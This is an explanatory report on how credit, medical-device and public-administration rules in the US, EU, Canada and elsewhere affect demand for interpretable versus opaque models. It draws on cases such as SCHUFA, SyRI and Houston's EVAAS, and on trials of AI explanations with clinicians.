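Bank supervisors have favoured interpretable models less directly, by requiring banks to understand the models they use. From 2011 the main document was SR 11-7, a letter in which the Federal Reserve told banks to justify each model's design, have independent staff challenge it, and compare its predictions with what happened. SR 11-7 was formally guidance too, but examiners criticised banks that fell short of it. A bank could get a random forest through this process, but it would need more tests and paperwork than a scorecard.

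The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps much of the old advice on validation, including checks that a model's design is conceptually sound. But it sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Examiners can still object when poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law, as KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes. They could therefore still object to a bank that sends out inaccurate refusal notices.

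The new guidance is also narrower. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It leaves out generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which can act on its own, because both are new and changing quickly. At the same time, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

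Non-bank lenders were already largely outside this system. Financial-technology companies held about 14% of American personal loans in 2022, according to figures cited in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026). These companies still have to send refusal notices, but bank examiners do not routinely inspect their models.

The April bulletin promised a request for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems. The consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned on July 9. On November 4 the OCC published a framework for its own examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a title that uses the federal government's new term for AI. The framework covers the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left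 out, and lists credit decisions as one use.

The OCC's AI supervisory framework treats explainability as one of several factors in deciding how risky a use is. Examiners consider whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for a refusal notice (Legal 500, *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk*, 2026). Real-time credit decisions fall in the highest of four risk tiers, and AI-assisted underwriting in the one below. But the framework creates no new requirements, and banks do not have to assess themselves against it (Greenberg Traurig, *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems*, 2026). The OCC (2026) says that risk may depend on the consequences of a failure, the system's autonomy and the degree of human oversight rather than on technical sophistication. An opaque model might therefore satisfy an examiner if a person checks its decisions.

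### Europe and Canada

European law puts more weight on whether a machine made the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids fully automated decisions with serious effects on a person, unless they are necessary for a contract, a law permits them or the person explicitly agrees. Article 15 gives people facing such decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice has since ruled on who owes this information and what it must contain.

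In C-634/21 (SCHUFA), decided in December 2023, a bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave them a poor score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no way to get an explanation, because the bank did not know how the score worked and the agency would not have been required to explain it.

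C-203/22 (Dun & Bradstreet Austria), decided in February 2025, started when a mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court said the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complicated formula would not, because she could not be expected to understand it. If the company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must show them to a regulator or court, which will decide what she can see.

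This second ruling helps interpretable models less than one might expect. The owner of such a model can publish every weight, but the court does not regard a formula alone as an explanation. A lender can give the kind of answer the court suggested with any model, by changing an input and running the model again. Our applicant would have scored 615 without the missed payments, and a bank with a random forest could work out a similar result in a fraction of a second. Interpretability would help more if a regulator inspected the model, because the regulator could check that the explanation matched the procedure "actually applied".

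The American duty to explain covers every refusal, automated or not, but lenders can meet it with four short phrases. The European right covers fewer decisions and applies only if the applicant asks, but it requires a fuller answer. A revised EU directive on consumer credit, which applies from November 20, 2026, adds a right to a clear explanation when a lender assesses creditworthiness automatically. The EU AI Act also classes most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. None of these laws forbids opaque models outright.

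Canada is tightening its supervision of models while the United States loosens its own. Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of guideline E-23 in September 2025, effective May 1, 2027. The guideline explicitly covers AI and machine learning. It expects institutions to rate each model's risk and control riskier models more strictly, with explainability among the factors to consider. A Canadian bank can still choose an opaque model but will have to do more work to defend that choice, much as American banks did under SR 11-7.

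### What lenders use

Surveys suggest that financial firms mostly explain their opaque models rather than replace them. In a survey of financial firms that the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024, three-quarters of respondents were already using AI. Most of those used some method to explain it, most commonly measures of feature importance and SHAP. Yet 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because they relied on models from outside suppliers, while 34% said they understood it completely.

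The survey covers insurance, trading and customer service as well as lending, and it relies on firms' own reports. It is also two years old, and its figures for language models will be the most out of date. But credit researchers give a similar account. Geng and colleagues say that financial institutions commonly use the post-hoc methods SHAP and LIME. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, call this approach close to a default in credit risk.

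Their experiment suggests why lenders tolerate it. They trained several models on a public dataset of 32,581 loans and tested them on 6,517, of which 1,422 ended in default. AUC in the table is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid.

| Model | AUC | Missed defaults | Good applicants refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five models | 0.954 | 364 | 40 |
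| Random forest | 0.940 | 370 | 44 |
| XGBoost | 0.936 | 410 | 22 |
| Logistic regression | 0.866 | 473 | 570 |

Logistic regression, the usual basis of a scorecard, wrongly refused 570 people who would have repaid, while the random forest refused 44. If a missed default costs ten times as much as a wrong refusal, the forest's mistakes cost about 29% less than logistic regression's. Under the same assumption, the elaborate ensemble saves less than 2% more. The gap between logistic regression and the forest is too big for most lenders to ignore, but it likely overstates what a lender loses by using an interpretable model. Each model used a cut-off that ignores the relative cost of the two mistakes, and plain logistic regression is a weak example of an interpretable model. Generalized additive models can also fit curved relationships, and a lender can still read the reasons for a refusal directly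 from their terms.

### How accurate the explanations are

Post-hoc explanations are useful to a lender only if they name the right factors. FinRegLab, an American non-profit that studies financial technology, worked with researchers at Stanford University to test whether they do. They applied open-source explanation tools and tools from several companies to simple and complex credit models. In one test, they changed the factors that a tool had identified as reasons for a refusal and checked whether the predicted risk fell by more than when they changed randomly chosen factors.

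The better tools passed, even on complex models, but others did poorly and no tool was best at everything. This is encouraging for lenders with opaque models, because a careful one can probably find a tool that identifies the factors that really drove a decision. But a lender that chooses carelessly could end up with a bad tool, and the applicant would have no way of telling.

Pratama and Tseng compared two popular explanation methods, SHAP and LIME. The methods shared eight of their ten most important factors for the ensemble but ranked them quite differently. Only one factor was in the top three of both, and LIME ranked home ownership first while SHAP ranked it eleventh. These rankings were averages over many applicants, so they do not show how often individual refusal notices would differ. But a notice usually has room for about four reasons, so the order matters. On average, the four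 largest factors accounted for 72% of an applicant's explanation.

An accurate explanation of a model can still mislead the applicant. In this dataset, a previous default ranked sixteenth of seventeen factors for the ensemble, although it was one of the strongest in logistic regression. The ensemble relied on the loan grade, a rating from A to G that the lender had already assigned partly because of such defaults. A letter that cites the grade describes the model accurately, but it doesn't tell the applicant that an old default is the underlying problem. An interpretable model that used the same grade would have the same fault, so this is more a reason to choose inputs carefully than to choose a particular kind of model.

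### Letters written by language models

Some researchers propose using a language model to turn SHAP's list of numbers into a readable letter. Pratama and Tseng tested the idea with Phi-2, a small model with 2.7 billion parameters, by closely checking one of its explanations. The applicant was 34, earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The ensemble estimated the risk of default at 94%.

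The main reason was the size of the loan, which the combined SHAP and LIME scores put well ahead of every other factor. Phi-2's letter left it out and cited the applicant's age, income and venture plans, all of which lowered the risk according to the scores. Three of the four claims that the researchers could check had the direction of the effect backwards. Age was not among the four main factors that the researchers had put in the prompt. Citing it could be expensive for the lender, because ECOA prohibits age discrimination against applicants and the letter would wrongly suggest that the lender had counted age against this one.

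A single case can't show how often this happens, as Pratama and Tseng stress, and Phi-2 was far behind the leading models of 2026. Geng and colleagues tested the stronger GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 39,239 loans made through LendingClub, an online lender, between 2007 and 2011. When given a ranking of factors, the models almost always kept the right ones at the top. When they had to produce the ranking themselves, their rankings generally agreed poorly with those from SHAP or from the coefficients of a logistic regression. Worked examples helped with the logistic regression, but not consistently with XGBoost, whose inputs interact in more complicated ways.

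The two experiments set different tasks, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Geng and colleagues asked for ranked lists in a strict format, which leaves little room for mistakes, while Phi-2 had to write prose and say whether each factor raised or lowered the risk. A stronger model would probably write better prose, though that still needs testing. In the meantime, a lender can check each letter automatically. Pratama and Tseng suggest confirming that every factor in the letter was in the prompt, that its stated effect on risk is correct and that the most important factor appears. If a letter fails, the lender can send a standard template instead. These checks cost almost nothing and would have flagged the Phi-2 letter.

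### Does post-hoc explanation absorb the demand?

SHAP is probably enough for most of what lenders must explain. It is free, it works with the models lenders already prefer, and its output fits the four short reasons that an American notice requires. European law requires more, but the Court of Justice has accepted in principle a kind of explanation that any model can provide. The rules do make opaque models somewhat more expensive, because lenders have to choose a good explanation tool, test it and document the results. Little of that money reaches anyone who builds interpretable models, because lenders spend it on making opaque ones acceptable.

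Some lenders will still prefer an interpretable model because the reasons for a decision come directly from the score, so they don't have to prove that a separate explanation method approximates the model well. This matters most to lenders that have few specialists or expect a serious inspection. But many of them already have a scorecard that works, and the industry learns very little when they keep using it. An additive model that matched a random forest would be more attractive, but lenders would then buy it mainly for its accuracy, with the duty to explain as a secondary reason.

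Stricter enforcement could change this. If examiners regularly compared refusal letters with the models behind them, and penalised lenders when SHAP and LIME gave conflicting reasons, opaque models would cost more to defend. American policy has moved the other way since 2025. Canada's guideline may provide a better test after May 2027, although the country's few large banks can afford a lot of documentation.

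The OCC's framework may create little demand for research on language models themselves. A bank that let one make credit decisions would have to trace each refusal to a reason. It would be much cheaper to leave the decision to a conventional credit model, calculate the reasons with SHAP and have the language model write the letter. Geng and colleagues recommend this division of labour, which gives the bank a readable explanation for every applicant without anyone having to look inside the language model.

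## Medicine: reviewable advice, approved black boxes and what clinicians use

American lenders can explain why they refused credit without understanding the model behind the decision. Medicine comes closer to rewarding interpretability itself, because software that advises doctors can avoid regulation as a medical device if a doctor can independently review the basis of its advice. But a company can also sell an opaque model to hospitals by showing the regulator that the model performs well, and most of the AI now sold for reading scans reached the market this way.

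### Advice that a doctor can check

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps professionals diagnose or treat patients, from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance for developers, explains the four conditions that such software must meet:

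- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as heart traces and genetic sequences.

- It works with medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis and test results or published clinical guidelines.

- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient or carer.

- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they can decide without relying mainly on the software.

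In its earlier guidance, from September 2022, the FDA interpreted these conditions narrowly. It counted software as a device if the software gave a single recommendation, gave a risk score for a particular disease, or was meant for urgent decisions. McCarty (2026) writes in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance* that the 2022 guidance "set a dismal record for pushback".

In January 2026 the FDA said it no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency also changed its main reason for objecting to urgent uses, according to the National Law Review. It used to say that software output for urgent decisions didn't count as a recommendation, and now its main concern is whether a doctor has time to review the advice. Software for critical, time-sensitive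 decisions is still usually a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the changes incremental. The enforcement policy is also weaker than a statutory exemption, because the FDA can withdraw it without asking Congress.

The FDA would not now regulate a tool that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test for heart strain. If the tool predicted trouble within the next 24 hours, it would count as a medical device, presumably because a doctor would have little time to check the prediction. It would also count as a device if it used genetic variants with no established relevance. All three versions could use the same kind of model.

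The FDA recommends that developers tell doctors in plain language which inputs the software needs, how it works in general, what data it is based on and how well it performed in validation studies. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and flag any that are missing. A developer can describe the general method as machine learning, so the FDA does not insist on a model that is interpretable by design.

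Documentation can still fall short. In one of the FDA's examples, developers trained software on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. Doctors get a summary of the software's performance and have enough time to consider its advice. The FDA would nevertheless regulate it as a device, because doctors cannot tell exactly which inputs it uses, whether the developers kept training and test data separate, or which variables most influenced a recommendation.

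A points-based model supplies those influential variables automatically. A developer with an opaque model could probably supply them using SHAP, because the guidance sets no standard for how closely an explanation must match the model. The guidance therefore gives interpretable models a fairly small advantage, much like the one American credit rules give scorecards.

The exemption also helps least in the areas where opaque models perform best. Software that reads scans counts as a medical device even if its workings are easy to follow. So does software that raises an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, even if it only adds up ten numbers. Less urgent advice based on a patient's records can be exempt, but developers can often produce it without machine learning, by matching the records to clinical guidelines.

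### Clearance on performance

Most AI-enabled devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. On an earlier version of the FDA's list, 1,195 of 1,247 AI-enabled devices had come through 510(k), according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. To get clearance for software that reads scans, a company usually tests it on images for which experts have established the right answer. The company doesn't have to explain how its neural network recognises a tumour.

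The list had grown to 1,614 entries by September 4, 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor. It had 1,451 at the end of 2025, of which 1,104 (76%) were in radiology. The FDA finds devices for the list by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and warns that it is not comprehensive.

Nobody seems to have counted how many of these devices use an interpretable method, and the public summaries would make that difficult. Of the 1,016 devices on the list in December 2024, the summaries for 567 named a technique such as machine learning, deep learning or convolutional neural networks. Another 291 summaries used only basic AI terms, and 158 gave no AI-specific detail.

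The summaries often lack evidence of performance too. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored about 1,000 of them on a 17-point scale, and the average was 3.3. More than half contained no performance figure. The FDA may have seen better evidence than it published, but a hospital can't use evidence it hasn't seen when deciding what to buy.

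A medical device with an interpretable design still has to be tested. IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease without a specialist, is easier to follow than most image models because it uses separate detectors for signs that eye doctors already look for, such as small haemorrhages. Its developers had to run a trial with 900 patients at ten primary-care sites before the FDA authorised the device in 2018. It found about 87% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others.

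### The disclosure rule for health records

Many predictive tools in hospital records systems fall outside the FDA's device review. The main federal disclosure rule for these tools came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies records software. From January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool had to give users access to 31 facts about the tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These included who had paid for the tool, what data it was trained on and how well it performed. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. The California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures, called "model cards", to nutrition labels.

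The rule reached almost every American hospital. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians had a certified system, according to survey data that ONC used (Legal 500, *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course*, 2026).

On October 28, 2026, ONC published a rule called HTI-5 that abolishes both duties from December 28. It also removes similar disclosure requirements for tools based on clinical evidence. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, ONC relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. Developers had an interest in that finding because they paid for the model cards. ONC also argued that compliance discouraged investment, and that the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules already covered the safety of algorithms.

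A large majority of commenters opposed the change, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some pointed out that the cards were mainly useful to the hospital staff who choose and monitor software, so it mattered little if doctors ignored them at the bedside. Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, although a small hospital may struggle to get them from a large vendor. ONC may revisit its oversight of AI in its next rule, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

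The cards described a tool's data and testing, not how it reached a prediction for a particular patient. A developer could fill one in for a completely opaque model. Repealing the cards therefore weakens demand for documented testing more than demand for interpretable models.

### Generative AI as a device

No device on the FDA's list used generative AI as of September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. But in March the FDA gave Breakthrough designation to a model from Cognita that drafts findings from chest X-rays. The designation speeds up development and review but does not permit sale. In June the imaging company Aidoc announced the same status for a similar product, as Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports.

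On August 18 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to regulate such products. It suggests a "competency assessment", loosely based on how physicians train and qualify. A developer would test the model on benchmarks and then confirm in clinical use that it works as intended. The amount of scrutiny would depend on how much harm a wrong output could do and how independently the model acts. After approval, manufacturers might also have to monitor the general-purpose model underneath their product, since its developer could change it.

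Under this approach, the FDA would judge a model by its answers. The agency's discussion paper mentions clinical decision support, the category in which a doctor's ability to review the reasoning matters most, only in a footnote, according to Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past*. According to the same article, the approach would almost certainly require changes to the law. The discussion paper is not draft guidance, and the FDA received more than 500 comments on it, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The agency could still ask for evidence about a model's internal workings, but its proposal gives developers little reason to pay for that research.

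### Explanation or validation

Bektaş and Gönen (2025) argue in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* that doctors will not rely on a model that cannot justify its output, and that an opaque model may depend on a coincidence in its training data that nobody notices until it harms a patient. They consider post-hoc explanations a poor substitute for interpretable design. Advocates of such design often cite a pneumonia-risk model that treated asthma as protective, a mistake that a readable model made visible.

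One of their alternatives is multiple kernel learning, which bases predictions on how similar patients are:

K(i, j) = β₁K₁(i, j) + β₂K₂(i, j) + … + βₘKₘ(i, j)

Each K on the right measures how similar patients i and j are in one respect, such as the activity of a particular group of genes. Its weight β, which cannot be negative, sets how much that similarity counts. If the weight is zero, the model ignores those genes. In earlier research that Bektaş and Gönen describe, a model of this kind predicted tumour volume at least as accurately as methods such as random forests, while using far fewer features. Researchers can see from the weights which groups of genes matter, but not necessarily how they affect the tumour.

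Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued against relying on explanations in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). A heat map on an X-ray can show which part of a lung was useful to the model, but not whether the model responded to the shape of a shadow, its brightness or an irrelevant mark. Doctors tend to assume that it used the same features they would have used. The researchers therefore recommended thorough testing on patients from inside and outside the hospital where the model was developed. They still saw a use for explanations in developing and auditing models.

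In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen similarly argue that post-hoc explanations offer only a false sense of understanding, and that regulators should concentrate on safety and effectiveness, with clinical trials where necessary. Medicine has long accepted treatments on that basis. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for almost a century without knowing how it worked.

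Both camps distrust post-hoc explanations, and Bektaş and Gönen also want testing on outside data. The camps disagree about whether a well-tested opaque model is good enough. That depends partly on how much accuracy an interpretable model would lose, and partly on whether testing would catch the faults that someone reading the model could see.

The sepsis model sold by Epic, the largest American vendor of hospital records systems, supports both the case for outside testing and the case for models that people can inspect. It was a simple model, a form of logistic regression, but Epic kept the details private. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021) reports a test on more than 27,000 patients, in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Its simple design had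 not made it work well, and it took outside testing to expose the problem. But the model also used doctors' antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise an alarm after a doctor already suspected infection. Anyone who could read the model might have questioned that before a hospital switched it on.

### Trials with clinicians

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) reports one of the larger tests of AI explanations. The study asked 457 hospital clinicians to use written cases and chest X-rays to judge whether patients' acute respiratory failure was caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some clinicians saw only the AI's predictions, while others also saw heat maps of the areas of the X-ray that had influenced them.

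Clinicians on their own were right 73% of the time. A sound model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. Clinicians were also given deliberately biased models, including one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 with them, a difference small enough to be chance. The heat maps should have alerted clinicians to the bias by highlighting irrelevant parts of the image, but they rarely did. Replacing a sound model with a biased one lowered accuracy by about 14 points, while adding heat maps raised it by roughly two at most.

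Newer trials have tried explanations closer to the way specialists think. Chanda and colleagues built a system that points out recognised signs of melanoma, such as irregular pigment. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) tested it with 116 clinicians, and *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) tested it with 76 dermatologists. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. Their model compared parts of each image with typical examples.

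| Trial | Clinicians | AI without explanation | AI with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, sound model | 457 | 2.9 points above baseline | 4.4 points above baseline |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased model | 457 | 11.3 points below baseline | 9.1 points below baseline |
| Chanda and colleagues (2024) | 116 | about 72% accuracy | about 73% accuracy |
| Chanda and colleagues (2025) | 76 | comparison group | 2.8 points more accurate |
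| Nicolson and colleagues | 10 | average error of 15.7 days | average error of 14.3 days |

The 2025 melanoma trial is the only one here with a statistically significant gain from explanations. In the sonographer trial, the model's predictions cut average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations improved accuracy much less overall, helping some sonographers and making others worse. That trial had only ten participants, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from explanations.

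Explanations can also make doctors too willing to agree. For *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster and colleagues gave 220 physicians simulated AI advice on chest X-rays. When the advice was right, physicians who saw the important area highlighted were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw similar past cases instead. When the advice was wrong, the figures fell to 23.6% and 26.1%. Neither kind of explanation did much to help physicians notice bad advice.

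These trials mostly tested explanations of image models in simulated decisions. They don't show whether an interpretable model for tabular data would help a doctor on a ward, or how many errors its developers would catch before release. Still, the results make it hard to sell explanations to hospitals as a reliable way to improve diagnosis.

### What hospitals pay for

Hospitals mostly get predictive models along with other software. In *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (2025), Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those had models from the company that supplied their records system. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. The survey did not establish what hospitals would pay for an interpretable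 model, but companies that supply models with their records systems rarely have to compete on interpretability.

Where insurers pay separately for AI, evidence of benefit matters more. In 2020 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, agreed to pay hospitals up to $1,040 extra per patient for Viz.ai software that uses a neural network to look for strokes on scans. The criteria included substantial clinical improvement but not interpretability, and Viz.ai showed that improvement largely with evidence that specialists heard about patients sooner.

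Medical buyers therefore seem to pay for performance and convenience, although many don't check performance very carefully. Interpretability is worth most to developers of software that gives non-urgent advice, who can use it to avoid the cost and delay of device clearance. Many of them can do this with published guidelines and good documentation, without paying for a better interpretable model.

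## Public administration: the duty to give reasons and what governments buy

A hospital can adopt an opaque model because it works, but a government usually has to show that its decisions are lawful as well as accurate. Public bodies therefore have the strongest motive of the three sectors to buy models that people can inspect. Yet agencies that lost in court over secret algorithms mostly stopped using them rather than buying better ones, and most newer rules require documentation rather than interpretable models. Aleph Alpha, a German company that offered governments explainable language models, stopped competing on models in 2024.

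### Why a public body owes reasons

Someone refused a benefit can't apply to another state the way a refused borrower can try another bank. Their only option is to challenge the decision, which requires knowing the grounds for it. Judges also need the grounds to check whether officials considered the right facts and stayed within their powers.

The duty has different sources in different countries. Dutch law requires sound reasons for administrative decisions, and French law requires reasons for most unfavourable ones. In the United States, the Constitution's guarantee of due process entitles people to notice and a fair hearing before the government takes away their liberty or property, which can include a public job. English law has no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes require them, and courts often infer a duty from fairness.

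These duties are older than AI and apply whatever method an official uses. An agency that uses an opaque model has trouble meeting them when nobody there can reconstruct why the model produced a particular result.

### Houston's teacher scores

Between 2011 and 2015 the Houston school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical system from the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the average across Texas. The district then sorted teachers into five categories using an index:

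index = EVAAS score / standard error of the score

An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest category. A teacher who scored 3 points below average would fall into it if the standard error were 1.4, which gives an index of −2.1, but not if it were 1.6, which gives −1.9. For several years, pupils' results made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

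SAS kept its code secret even from the district, which did not check the scores. An expert working for the teachers could not reproduce them, despite having far more access than any teacher would. The district would not promptly correct a mistake it found in one teacher's score, because SAS would have to rerun the analysis for everyone, which would cost money and might change other teachers' scores.

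The teachers' union sued. In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas let the teachers' due-process claim go ahead because they had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. It relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have the samples retested. The court dismissed the teachers' other claims, including one that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational measure of teaching. On this reasoning, a government may use a poor measure, but it can't fire people over a score that nobody outside the supplier can check.

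The court wrote that the proper remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact", because it did not want to force SAS to publish its code. The district, which had ended its contract with SAS in 2016, settled in October 2017. It agreed not to dismiss teachers over such scores as long as the teachers cannot independently test the scores, according to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs. The local union's president said the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

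A more readable model would have solved only part of this problem, because each score depended on the results of other teachers' pupils across the state. A teacher with the complete formula would still have needed those results to check their own score.

### The Dutch fraud-detection system

SyRI was a Dutch system for finding people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The law behind it let the social affairs ministry combine 17 categories of personal data, including employment, tax and housing records. A risk model then selected people to investigate. The ministry could keep a report on someone for two years without telling them. It ran five projects under the law, all in what officials called problem districts.

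The government described SyRI's model as a "simple decision tree" and said it gave people points for each risk indicator, with more points for rarer ones, and flagged those who reached a cut-off. One example of a warning sign was a bank balance that had grown enormously within a year. If that description was right, SyRI was about as easy to follow as the points-based model that refused the loan applicant. But the government would not reveal the indicators, because it thought people would change their behaviour to avoid detection, and the judges couldn't confirm that the model was a decision tree.

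The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) found that the law violated the right to private life because the use of SyRI was not transparent or verifiable enough. Without seeing the indicators, the court could not rule out that the model was treating poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud. It also objected to the amount of data involved and the lack of an independent review before each project, which publishing the model would not have changed. The judges said that other legal safeguards might compensate for some secrecy.

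The court held that the SyRI provisions did not bind the claimant organisations or the people whose interests they represented. It refused to order the government to disclose the risk models, partly because the claimants could seek disclosure through a separate administrative procedure. The government did not appeal, and this system was also withdrawn.

Courts sometimes require disclosure. In 2017 the Dutch Council of State, a high administrative court, considered AERIUS, software that estimates how much nitrogen a project will deposit on nature reserves. It held that ministers had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the software so that objectors could check its results. Such rulings slightly favour readable models, because a simple formula is easier to publish and defend.

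Neither the Houston nor the SyRI ruling required an interpretable model, and an agency that has to stop using its algorithm can go back to human judgement without buying anything. The rulings probably discourage secrecy more than they encourage interpretability, and SyRI shows that an interpretable model can still be kept secret.

### Rules for public algorithms

Legislators have since written more specific rules. The table gives their main requirements.

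| Rule | Main requirement | Inspectable computation or documentation? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Suppliers make high-risk systems clear enough for users to interpret the output, and provide instructions | Mostly documentation |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Users of high-risk systems explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision to the person affected | An explanation, without access to the computation |
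| France's Digital Republic Act (2016) | Agencies disclose that they used an algorithm and, on request, the data, parameters and any weights applied to the person's case | Closest to inspectable computation |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Departments assess a system's impact, publish the result and explain decisions | Documentation, with a right for the government to test systems |
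| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Departments publish a record of each tool in scope | Documentation |
| Dutch algorithm register | Agencies publish descriptions of their algorithms | Documentation |

The two EU articles could affect the most people, because the Act's high-risk uses include many decisions about welfare, education, migration and policing. In July 2026, according to the National Law Review, the EU postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk category, so it will probably be of little use to people until those duties apply.

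Once Article 13 applies, suppliers will have to tell users about a system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, give them information that helps explain its output. A supplier could probably satisfy it with an opaque model, a post-hoc explanation tool and a good manual. Article 86 requires even less technical detail. The Court of Justice's rulings on credit scores also cover public bodies that automate decisions, but they don't require a readable model either.

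French law goes further by letting someone whom an algorithm has refused a benefit ask which data it used, where they came from, and how much each parameter counted in their case. An agency can read those weights directly from a points-based model, but would have to estimate them for a random forest. In 2018 France's Constitutional Council added that an agency must be able to explain a fully automated decision in detail and in an intelligible form. It therefore barred agencies from basing decisions solely on algorithms that revise their own rules without the agency's control and approval. The Council did not ban neural networks that stay fixed after training, but an agency would struggle to explain one in the detail required. The law makes exceptions for legally protected secrets, and agencies can avoid the strictest requirement by having an official make the final decision.

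Canada's directive sorts systems into four levels by potential impact and requires fuller explanations at higher levels. It also requires departments to secure the right to inspect and test proprietary systems. Houston's school district might have avoided its lawsuit if its contract had included that right and it had shared what it found with teachers. The directive still allows a department to use an opaque model if it tests the model and explains each decision meaningfully.

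### Compliance

Government bodies have been slow to follow even the rules that require only paperwork. Britain made its standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024, but only 33 records had been published by January 2025, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. The Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems across central government in October 2024 and found only about 5% in the national register. Agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems they were using.

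In Canada, researchers at Western University identified about 300 automated tools in the federal government in 2024, when departments had published only around 20 impact assessments. That gap overstates noncompliance, since many of the tools don't make or support decisions about people, and the directive doesn't cover some older systems. The Dutch count also included experiments and internal tools. These figures are up to two years old, and the registers have grown since. Still, an agency that can leave its algorithm off a register for years is under little pressure to replace it.

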